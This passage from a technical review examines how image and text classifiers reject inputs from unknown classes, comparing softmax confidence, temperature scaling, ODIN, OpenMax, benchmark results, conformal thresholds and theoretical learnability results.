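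Song and colleagues also found that better calibration does not guarantee better rejection. On the first dataset, the simple classifier had a lower calibration error after scaling than a more complex network (3.1% against 3.9%). But its unscaled confidence was worse at detecting fetal scans, which belonged to none of its classes (AUROC 0.936 against 0.960). When they applied the complex network to breast images from the other dataset, the temperature fitted on the original data raised its calibration error slightly, from 18.3% to 19.4%.

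### When softening adds separation

Softening separates known from unknown inputs better when known inputs have one or two logits close to the largest and many far below it, while unknown inputs have flatter logits. A higher temperature gives more weight to the classes with low logits, which moves known inputs up the confidence ranking. The 2017 networks apparently behaved this way on photographs of scenes and objects unlike their known classes, but the 2025 test shows that other networks may not.

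There is less reason to expect this for unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. A fox image looks somewhat like a dog and a cat but nothing like a truck, so its logits may be spread out much like those of a dog image. A high temperature would then raise both images in the confidence ranking.

At SofterMax's temperatures, with a handful of known classes, softening mostly moves the threshold. The new threshold may well be better, as the gain on SNIPS suggests, but adjusting the threshold on the original probabilities could do nearly the same. With 100 or more known classes, even a temperature of 1.4 can reorder inputs noticeably, but Lin and Xu's tests used at most 42.

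## Whether unknown inputs lie far from the known classes

Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives 100 fox pictures, and the network maps 70 of them to features among those of real dogs. A rule that rejects inputs whose features fall outside a ball around the dogs' features can reject only the other 30. Open-space risk therefore matters in practice only to the extent that unknown inputs fall in open space.

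Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for rejection methods, build this into the definition of the risk. They replace volume with the probability of meeting an input:

R_O(f) = A_U / (A_U + A_K)

Here A_U is the probability that the classifier accepts an unknown input, and A_K is the probability that it accepts a known one. If known and unknown inputs are equally common, the risk is the share of accepted inputs that are unknown. A ball that accepts 95% of dogs (known) and 70% of foxes (unknown) has a risk of 0.70 / 1.65, or 0.42, however small its volume.

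### Classes held out from the same dataset

Liang and colleagues also tested ODIN on unknowns that closely resemble the known classes. They trained three networks on 80 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns. For comparison, they tested the same networks on cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

| Network | Held-out classes, softmax | Held-out classes, ODIN | Tiny ImageNet, softmax | Tiny ImageNet, ODIN |
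|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 22.7 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 80.4 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 46.7 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 82.4 | 78.4 | 68.3 | 34.3 |

ODIN hardly helped with the held-out classes. For the DenseNet, it lowered the probability version of open-space risk from 47% to 46% on those classes, but from 43% to 19% on Tiny ImageNet.

Liang and colleagues also used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much each set of unknown images differed from the known ones. It compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity across the two sets. The discrepancy was 0.057 for the held-out classes and 0.40 for the cropped photographs. An unknown class can be hard to distinguish from a known one. The DenseNet, for example, produced very similar patterns of logits for a picture of an apple, which was a known class, and one of a red pepper, which was not.

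Distance between datasets does not fully explain the results. Tiny ImageNet photographs that were shrunk instead of cropped had a discrepancy of only 0.095. Plain softmax on the DenseNet accepted 84.4% of them, about the same share as for the held-out classes, yet ODIN cut that to 46.3%. Zhang and colleagues leave these shrunken photographs out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Some of ODIN's gain may therefore have come from traces of the resizing.

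These results show that a softmax score could not separate the held-out classes from the known ones, but not why. The unknown images might lie among the known ones in feature space, or they might lie far away in a region where softmax is still confident. A bound on distance would help only in the second case.

### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigated this distinction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. ReLU networks can become more confident far from their training data, yet published AUROCs for detecting unknown inputs with softmax confidence mostly range from 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the task typically add only one to five points. They attribute softmax confidence's performance to two tendencies of trained networks.

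One reason unknown inputs can get low confidence is the layout of the last layer's weights. Training gives the classes' weight vectors similar lengths and spreads them almost evenly, so three vectors would be about 120 degrees apart. It also gathers each class's features around that class's vector. An unknown input gets low confidence if its features land near a boundary between classes, and under some simplifying assumptions the even layout makes these low-confidence regions as large as possible. Pearce and colleagues tested this by training a network on three classes of handwritten digits with the last layer's weights fixed in various layouts. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every layout, but only the even layout and the one the network learned freely gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

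The other tendency is filtering. A deep network learns features that distinguish its known classes and discards most other information. Unknown inputs seldom contain those features at full strength or in the usual combinations, so their feature vectors tend to be short or to point between the directions of the classes. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect in a simplified formula:

confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖h‖ · (1/(K − 1) + c))]

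Here ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class's weight vector. The formula assumes the even layout and treats the other classes as equally distant. With ten classes, a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length lowers the confidence to 0.95, and reducing the cosine to 0.5 as well lowers it to 0.70.

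Halving the length has the same effect on softmax as a temperature of 2, but only for that input. This gives some support to DOC and SofterMax, which both rely on unknown inputs getting middling probabilities.

Pearce and colleagues also looked for inputs that pass through the filter. They trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits. In a two-dimensional plot, by contrast, a network has little to filter, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example. They argue that such plots have made softmax look less reliable than it is on images.

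### Overlap and extrapolation

To find out why softmax still fails, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unknowns. They scored every input by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are even, and by an estimate of how dense the known data are around it in feature space. They made this estimate by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training features.

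The density score can reject an input anywhere outside the known clusters, even where softmax is confident, so its AUROC minus that of entropy estimates the loss from extrapolation. The remaining gap between the density score's AUROC and 100% counts as the loss from overlap, where unknown inputs have the same features as known ones. The table gives AUROC in percent and the two losses in percentage points.

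| Known dataset | Softmax entropy | Density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The published table has 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density score and the average both imply 10.7.)

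On average, unknown inputs that fell inside the known clusters (overlap) caused more of the loss than those that fell outside (extrapolation), so rejecting everything outside the clusters recovered only about a third of the loss. The balance varied a lot, from digits and clothing, where extrapolation was the larger problem, to house numbers and photographs, where overlap dominated.

The split is only an estimate. Any flaw in the density model counts as overlap, which inflates the overlap share. The extrapolation figure also includes the effect of ambiguous known inputs, which deserve low confidence and so make unknown inputs harder to pick out. Inputs that coincide in the last layer may still differ in earlier layers.

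Even so, the result is striking because the unknowns came from unrelated datasets, which most researchers would call far from the known classes. Inputs that look different can still have similar features. In one experiment, the known classes were three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, and the network consistently gave handwritten digits the features of boots. A bound on distance in feature space would accept those digits.

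Better features can reduce both losses. Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Entropy then had an average AUROC of 99.5%, and the density score was almost perfect. These five subjects have very little in common, though, so the test doesn't measure how well either score would detect a new flower species when the network was trained on other flowers.

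### The familiarity hypothesis

Vaze and colleagues had found that the maximum-logit score works well. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) similarly propose that it succeeds mainly because unknown images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated an average of about ten features above a level of 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the known classes formed six clusters away from the centre, and most of the unknown images lay in the middle.

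That picture weakens the case against unbounded regions, at least for ordinary images. If unknown images mostly land in the middle, few fall in the distant part of an accepted half-space, and a high enough threshold already excludes the middle.

Dietterich and Guyer then checked which features were responsible. They used photographs with the objects outlined, training a classifier on eight kinds of object and holding out seven others. They blurred the object in photographs of known classes to find which features depended on it. A feature that weakens when the object is blurred responds to the object's presence, and if it has a positive weight for the class, losing it lowers that class's logit.

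In the unknown photograph with the lowest maximum logit, that logit was about 7.5 below the class's average. Missing familiar features accounted for 6.2 of this gap. Features that count against the class when present, which a novel object might have activated, accounted for only 0.13. Across 857 unknown photographs, the familiar features produced nearly all the variation in the score.

Those features were more active in the unknown photographs with the highest logits than in an average known photograph. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang et al., 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier tends to confuse unknown classes with very similar known ones with high confidence.

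Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit would detect unknown classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, allowing for how much the features normally vary. With ten CIFAR-100 classes known and ten unknown, AUROC was 75.7% for the maximum logit and 54.0% for the distance. On ImageNet's hard unknown classes, the figures were 73.2% and 51.5%.

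The distance was barely better than chance, but Pearce and colleagues' density score, which also used Gaussian distributions, beat softmax on all five datasets. The choice of unknowns probably explains much of this difference. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from unrelated datasets, while Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 test used other classes from the same dataset. The methods also differed, since the density model gave each cluster its own shape and Pearce and colleagues tuned it for AUROC.

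The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. The third was that extra labelled classes would help by giving the network more specific features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to training raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten original logits. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 58.8% with the same extra classes.

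All three results fit the hypothesis, but they concern what affects the maximum logit. They don't show whether the features contain some sign of novelty that a different score could use. Mahalanobis distance is only one distance measure, and others have done better in larger tests.

### Near and far unknowns at scale

OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on shared sets of near and far unknowns. For the CIFAR datasets, the near unknowns are other small photographs of objects, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are too numerous and varied to divide unknowns this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how hard they were for existing methods to detect. The difference in difficulty between near and far unknowns is therefore built into the ImageNet tests, but comparing methods on the same group is still informative.

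The table shows AUROC in percent, with near unknowns first and far unknowns second. For each dataset, the first four methods use the same trained network. CIDER trains the features to form tight, well-separated clusters. ImageNet-1K is the full set of 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
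| Softmax, fitted temperature | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 / 89.6 | 76.4 / 79.5 | 80.3 / 90.2 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
| CIDER | 90.7 / 94.7 | 73.1 / 80.5 | 80.6 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 92.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

OpenMax, which rejects inputs by their distance from class means, did worse than plain softmax on near unknowns for all four datasets. It did better on far unknowns for three of them, though by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-200. Measuring distance to the nearest training examples gave the same pattern on ImageNet-1K, with 71.1% on near unknowns and 90.2% on far ones. These results are consistent with a distance bound mainly catching inputs far from the known data.

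The fitted temperature improved on plain softmax in all eight comparisons. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest gains, 1.1 and 2.3 points, came with 1,000 classes, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a mild temperature can reorder inputs more when there are many classes. None of these comparisons tested SofterMax's class thresholds.

Improving detection of far unknowns need not make detection of near ones worse. Across methods on ImageNet-1K, the AUROCs for near and far unknowns tended to rise together, although progress on near unknowns was slower. The best result on near unknowns, 82.2%, came from combining heavily distorted training images (AugMix) with a score that first removes weak feature activations (ASH). The same combination reached 96.1% on far unknowns. A simple classifier built on DINOv2, a network pre-trained on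 unlabelled images, also beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier on both groups.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) introduces three ImageNet tests that differ in how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Most methods worked well on the kinds of negative examples (examples to reject) used in training but tended to do poorly on classes that were new at test time. Training with the entropic open-set loss improved the results of almost every score applied afterwards, and OpenMax was among those that benefited most.

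*RankOOD* (2025) shows the same gap in FPR95 on the near and far collections that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. OpenMax accepted 63.5% of near unknowns and 33.1% of far ones, while softmax accepted 54.8% and 35.4%. Fitting a temperature left softmax's near figure at 54.8% and lowered the far one to 34.0%. These baselines appear to come from OpenOOD's own results, so they measure the same pattern again but don't independently confirm it.

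Detectors built on vision-language models also reject unknown inputs less reliably when those inputs lie near the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one that also uses labels for things outside the known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it accepted 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images. With ImageNet-1K, it accepted 18.2% of textures and 60.9% of NINCO, one of the near collections.

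### Inputs met in use and inputs made to deceive

A benchmark's average depends on its mixture of near and far unknowns. On ImageNet-1K, OpenMax's AUROC was 1.25 points lower than softmax's on near unknowns and 4.03 points higher on far ones. The overall AUROC is an average weighted by the share of each kind, so OpenMax scores higher unless more than 76% of the unknowns are near. The break-even point is 31% near unknowns on CIFAR-100 and about 2% on ImageNet-200. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires knowing which unknowns a particular system will receive, which no benchmark can show.

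In lecture slides, Dietterich (2021) argues that testing a classifier on unrelated datasets rarely reflects real use. A classifier that reads postcodes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. A system that identifies freshwater insects and other small stream animals, another of Dietterich's examples, is much more likely to encounter a species that is not on its list. By this argument, near unknowns deserve more weight than most tests have given them, though changes in lighting or cameras can also produce unfamiliar inputs.

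A method may also do well on far unknowns by detecting their style rather than what they show. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near unknowns as differing from the known classes only in what they show, and far unknowns as also differing obviously in style. A method that relies on style can wrongly reject a known class when it appears in a new style.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the inputs that a method should accept. On ImageNet-1K, softmax's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near unknowns and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most other methods also lost more than ten points on near unknowns. An input can lie far from the training data and still belong to a known class, as a blurred picture of a dog can. A method that strictly bounds the region it accepts may reject such inputs,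 and the usual tests do not count those errors.

The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of subjects. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most methods on natural images such as CIFAR and ImageNet, and it therefore searches for new settings on each benchmark. Single-object pictures also hide a problem that Dietterich and Guyer expect in ordinary scenes. If a photograph contains a dog and an unfamiliar animal, the dog activates all the familiar features, and the other animal goes undetected.

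Deliberate deception is a separate problem. Pearce and colleagues exclude it from their conclusions, and Bendale and Boult had already found that a softmax threshold does not solve the problem of fooling images. Dietterich and Guyer predict that existing attacks could easily hide an unknown object by raising one logit, and might also make a known object look unknown by lowering enough logits. An AUROC of 99% on ordinary photographs is little evidence of resistance to such attacks, because it measures performance on randomly chosen inputs, while an attacker can keep searching until one fools the classifier.

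Open-space risk matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs. Ordinary images may seldom fall in the distant parts of an accepted half-space, but an attacker can craft inputs that do, and a bound on distance from the known classes rejects them. An attacker can still imitate the features of a real known example, as the attacks on OpenMax's internal representations did, and a distance bound is designed to accept inputs with those features.

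## Whether a threshold can be set without examples of unknown classes

A classifier that rejects inputs by confidence or by distance needs a cut-off. Any cut-off has two error rates, the share of known inputs it wrongly rejects and the share of unknown inputs it wrongly accepts. Developers can estimate the first from labelled known examples held out of training, but the second depends on where unknown inputs fall, which known examples do not show.

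DOC and SofterMax set their thresholds using only examples of known classes, so they can at most control how often they wrongly reject inputs from those classes. Their formulas control this only loosely.

### Two or three standard deviations

If a class's probabilities followed a normal curve, SofterMax's threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, would reject 2.3% of the class's examples. DOC's threshold, three standard deviations below 1, would reject 0.27%.

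But a well-trained network's probabilities cluster just below 1, with a long tail of lower values. The four probabilities in the earlier example had a mean of 0.955 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A normal curve with those values puts 10% of the probabilities above 1, which is impossible.

If the shortfall from 1 instead follows an exponential distribution, with many small shortfalls and a few large ones, its standard deviation equals its mean, m. SofterMax's threshold is then 1 − 3m, and e⁻³, or 5.0%, of the examples fall below it. DOC's threshold is 1 − 4.24m, which rejects 1.4%, about five times the normal-curve figure.

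The share of examples rejected depends on how their probabilities are distributed. Suppose 81 of a class's 100 examples have a probability of 0.999 and 19 have 0.70. SofterMax's formula gives a threshold of 0.708, which rejects all 19. If two more examples drop to 0.70, the standard deviation grows and the threshold falls to 0.693, which rejects none. As long as the threshold stays above the minimum of 0.5, the only general guarantee is that SofterMax rejects at most 20% of the examples used to set it, and DOC at most 11%.

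DOC also fits its thresholds to training examples. Networks usually assign higher probabilities to these than to new inputs, so DOC probably rejects an even larger share of new inputs from known classes.

### A quantile of held-out scores

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, can set a threshold without depending on the shape of the distribution. One chooses α, the acceptable share of known inputs wrongly rejected, and scores n known examples held out from training (the calibration set). For scores that are high when an input is unusual, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the threshold as the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Confidence is low when an input is unusual, so the equivalent threshold is the j-th smallest confidence score, where j is α(n +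 1) rounded down, and the classifier rejects anything below it.

With 99 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest confidence. A new known input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the classifier rejects it only if it falls in the lowest five. The chance of a wrong rejection is thus 5%, whatever the score and however skewed its distribution. With fewer than 19 examples, α(n + 1) is below 1, and the classifier can meet the guarantee only by accepting every input. This limitation matters for classes as rare as some of the air-travel intents in ATIS.

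The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, stress that the rate for a particular set varies around the target, following a known Beta distribution. With 99 calibration examples, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and the true rate exceeds 5% for 44% of calibration sets. The rate varies much less with larger sets. Novello and colleagues split about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and aimed for a rejection rate of 10%. The actual rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about what the theory predicts.

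A lower threshold can make the guarantee hold for most individual calibration sets. Being 90% sure that the rate is at most 5% requires using the second-lowest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth-lowest. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) finds such thresholds with a numerical search, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a similar guarantee for calibration sets that are large enough. However, a lower threshold also accepts more unknown inputs.

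All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and new known inputs are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source. Recent work such as *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) still relies on it. If a new camera blurs every picture, a threshold set on sharp pictures may reject far more than 5% of the known inputs.

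The guarantees also don't limit how many unknown inputs the threshold accepts. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still accept 95% of known inputs, as guaranteed, but it would also accept 95% of unknown ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore stresses that how well the method flags outliers depends on the score.

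### Tuning on examples of unknown classes

Some methods use examples of unknown inputs to choose their settings.

| Method | Settings | Data used to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| DOC | A threshold for each class | Known examples |
| SofterMax | Temperature and a threshold for each class | Known examples |
| ODIN | Temperature and size of the pixel change | Known images and 1,000 images from each unknown dataset |
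| OpenMax | Number of distances fitted, number of logits reduced, confidence threshold | Known images and a sample of unknown ones |

For ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel change. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 tuning images and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known images, so they used unknown images to tune the score but not to set the threshold.

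Bendale and Boult chose OpenMax's settings by searching for the highest F-measure. They had considered a simpler rule, such as requiring that 90% of the training data have almost no chance of rejection, but found an absolute threshold hard to calibrate "because it depends on the unknown unknowns". They described their search as basic calibration and acknowledged that optimising a threshold over all unknown inputs "cannot be done experimentally".

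The objection to such tuning is that it gives a method information its users will not have. A developer who had 1,000 examples of the inputs a system will wrongly accept could also train on them. Tuning also makes comparisons uneven, because plain softmax confidence has no settings that could benefit from the extra images. Hsu and colleagues designed Generalized ODIN to avoid learning from unknown data.

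Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". They tested settings for their method, ODIN, across datasets, using seven tuning sets that included two kinds of random noise. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven gave identical results. With settings tuned on noise, the Wide ResNet accepted 26.5% of cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs, compared with 23.4% when tuned on those photographs and 38.9% for plain softmax. ODIN beat plain softmax in every combination.

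This is good evidence that ODIN does not need a sample of the exact dataset it will face. But tuning on the remaining set, cropped LSUN scenes, roughly doubled the DenseNet's FPR95 on the three sets of resized photographs. More importantly, all seven datasets were scenes, other photographs or noise, and none consisted of classes held out from the known dataset. For held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the DenseNet's best temperature was 1, and its best pixel change was only a tenth of the size that worked best on cropped Tiny ImageNet. The reply therefore holds much better for far unknowns than for near ones.

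### How common unknown inputs are

Even if we knew both error rates, the right threshold would depend on how many inputs come from unknown classes. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs and accepts 95% of those from known classes and 40% of those from unknown classes.

| | 5% unknown | 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs rejected | 475 | 250 |
| Unknown inputs rejected | 300 | 3,000 |
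| All rejections | 775 | 3,250 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 61% | 8% |
| Unknown inputs accepted | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of accepted inputs that are unknown | 2% | 30% |

Both columns use the same classifier and threshold. When unknown inputs are rare, most of the inputs the classifier rejects belong to known classes, and a person who reviews the rejections may stop taking them seriously. When half the inputs are unknown, only its rejections are reliable, not its acceptances.

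A looser threshold might accept 99% of known inputs and 70% of unknown ones. With 5% unknown, it produces 445 wrong acceptances and rejections in total, against 675 for the original threshold. With 50% unknown, it produces 3,550, against 2,250. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the looser threshold is therefore better with 5% unknown and worse with 50%. Even with 5% unknown, the original threshold is better if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.5 times as serious as a wrong rejection.

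Watching a system in use does not reveal the share of unknown inputs either, unless somebody labels a sample. In the setting with 5% unknown inputs, the classifier rejects 7.75% of all inputs. Its developers know that it rejects 5% of known inputs, so they can tell that some inputs are unfamiliar. But the rejection rate would be the same if 2.9% of inputs were unknown and the classifier caught all of them, or if half were unknown and it caught only 10.5%.

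### When rejection can be learned

More elaborate formulas cannot fully make up for the missing examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when any method trained only on known examples can learn to reject unknown inputs. They consider a set of possible situations, each with a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown inputs and a share α of unknown inputs. Rejection is learnable over that set if some training algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest risk that its family of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set. The risk is

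R_α = (1 − α) · R_known + α · R_unknown

where R_known and R_unknown are the average losses on known and unknown inputs.

Since training data without unknown inputs carry no information about α, the same classifier has to do well at every value of it. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_known + α · min R_unknown

for every α. (They use the infimum, the value that the risk can approach, in place of the minimum.) In other words, a single classifier must come as close as one likes to the best possible result on known inputs and on unknown inputs at the same time.

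This condition fails when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose the only known class is dogs, all of their features lie in one region, and 70% of foxes have features there too. A classifier that accepts everything in the region and nothing else has a risk of 0.7α, while one that rejects everything has a risk of 1 − α. Accepting is better if α is below 0.59 and worse if it is above, but dog pictures alone can't show which is true, however many there are. Fang and colleagues prove that rejection is therefore not learnable over all possible distributions, for any family of classifiers with at least two different ways of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected.

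Their next theorem shows that rejection is still not learnable when known and unknown inputs never overlap. It assumes that, for every point, the family contains a classifier that rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many points the family's classifiers can accept. It also assumes a finite VC dimension, which limits how many points the family can label in every possible way. Intuitively, a finite sample leaves the edge of the known region uncertain, and unknown inputs may lie just beyond the examples.

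Rejection can be learned under stronger assumptions. When known and unknown classes do not overlap, it is learnable for fully connected ReLU networks, and for thresholds on softmax confidence with or without a temperature, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result also requires that the network be large enough and that the loss for confusing two known classes be no greater than the loss for rejecting a known input. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

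Another positive result assumes that an equal mixture of known and unknown inputs has a density between 1/b and b, relative to a fixed notion of volume with a finite total. It also requires a classifier in the family that makes no errors, and a multi-class version of the VC limit. The density limit addresses the main objection to open-space risk, which is that unknown inputs may concentrate in a small region. If the total volume is 1 and b is 10, the unknown inputs alone have a density of at most 20, so a region with 0.1% of the volume can hold at most 2% of them. Measuring volume is therefore informative if the limit holds, but known examples cannot confirm that it does.

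Fang and colleagues present their theorems as support for softmax confidence and ODIN. The support is limited because the theorems show that some training algorithm succeeds with scores of this kind, but not that ordinary training does. Fang and colleagues also note that near unknowns may overlap with known inputs, and that rejection may not be learnable when they do. They leave a theory of near unknowns as an open question. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis to functions that rank inputs and again finds that learning is possible only under special conditions.

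Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability to let the algorithm keep drawing known examples until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. They prove that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is still not sufficient. Rejection becomes learnable if known and unknown inputs are always more than some distance τ apart, or if they do not overlap and either the known or the unknown inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. If the known region also has a limited diameter, one can fix the number of examples in advance.

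Their procedure accepts a point only if no unknown distribution consistent with the sample could include it. When the gap is τ, it accepts only points within τ of a training example. Bendale and Boult used the same balls around training examples to define open space. Here, the classifier is guaranteed to accept no unknown inputs and to wrongly reject fewer known ones as examples accumulate.

So a threshold can in principle be set without unknown examples, but someone has to supply τ. In the earlier example, known data fill the line from 2 to 4, so a radius of 0.5 accepts points up to about 4.5. If unknown inputs begin at 4.3, the classifier will accept some of them, and no number of known examples would reveal the mistake. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap, which is more plausible in the feature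 space of a well-trained network.

### Assuming a share and weighing the errors

If the share of unknown inputs cannot be estimated from known data, one can assume a value. Erlygin and colleagues give unknown classes a prior probability of 0.5 and, as before, spread them evenly over a sphere of possible feature vectors. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input is unknown. If an input's features are four times as likely under the known classes as under the unknown ones, that probability is 20% with a prior of 0.5, 1.3% with a prior of 0.05, and 69% with a prior of 0.9.

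MPRisk leaves the system's accept-or-reject decisions unchanged and ranks them by risk, so that people can review the least reliable ones. Its risk score is a weighted sum of four terms. Two cover accepted inputs, which may be unknown or belong to a different known class. The other two cover rejected inputs. One measures the risk that the input is known, and the other flags poor-quality features, such as those from a badly blurred face, because the system may have rejected the input wrongly.

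With equal weights, the three risks add up to the probability that the decision is wrong, which Chow's rule would use. Equal weights often worked badly in practice. Erlygin and colleagues measured how much reviewing the riskiest decisions first improves F1, where 1 is the best possible order and 0 is a random one. On a face-recognition benchmark, with a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown faces, equal weights scored 0.44 and tuned weights 0.83. On questions from Yahoo Answers, equal weights scored −0.15 and tuned weights 0.66. They attribute the low face-recognition score to the many small risks attached to rejected inputs, which together outweigh the rest of the sum.

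The score's performance therefore depends heavily on its weights, and choosing them takes labelled errors, including errors on unknown inputs. The people, authors and topics in the tuning data were different from those in the test, which is fairer than ODIN's setup. But the tuning data still had to match the test conditions, and Erlygin and colleagues did not examine what happens when the set of known classes or the costs of errors change. Tuning for a single overall measure can also make one kind of error harder to detect. On Yahoo Answers, where nearly all the errors were wrong rejections, the tuned score detected those with an AUROC of 0.90 but wrong acceptances with only 0.20, far worse than chance.

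### A high AUROC without a usable threshold

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so it does not show where to put the threshold or whether a threshold chosen from known data works well. Suppose 84% of known inputs score higher than every unknown input, and the other 16% score lower than every unknown input. The AUROC is then 84%. A threshold that accepts 84% of known inputs rejects every unknown one, but the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known inputs, also accepts every unknown one. The scores of known inputs alone give no reason to choose 84% over 95%.

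Liang and colleagues found something similar with plain softmax. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had a higher AUROC with one kind of random noise (84.3%) than with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs (82.0%). But at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the network accepted 99.2% of the noise and only 66.6% of the photographs.

Thresholds are even harder to choose when the data change during use. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy...*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested networks that keep adjusting to the unlabelled inputs they receive. Half the inputs were known (corrupted CIFAR-10 images) and half were unknown (corrupted images of house numbers). Each of the four methods in the table has its own filter for choosing which inputs to learn from. Li and Shelhamer compared these filters with an entropy threshold that they tuned for the best average of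 known and unknown accuracy. The table shows the percentage of known inputs accepted and labelled correctly ("known") and the percentage of unknown inputs rejected ("unknown").

| Method | AUROC | Own filter, known | Own filter, unknown | Tuned threshold, known | Tuned threshold, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoTTA | 68.1 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| OSTTA | 74.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
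| SAR | 80.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 66.1 | 78.5 |
| UniEnt | 87.2 | 68.5 | 77.0 | 65.2 | 89.5 |

SAR had a much higher AUROC than SoTTA, but its fixed entropy threshold rejected only 9.0% of unknown inputs, while SoTTA's filter rejected 68.0%. A tuned threshold raised SAR's figure to 78.5% but lowered its accuracy on known inputs by 16 points. When Li and Shelhamer tuned the threshold only for accuracy on known inputs, the methods rejected almost no unknown inputs. This is expected, because any rejection can only lower accuracy on known inputs.

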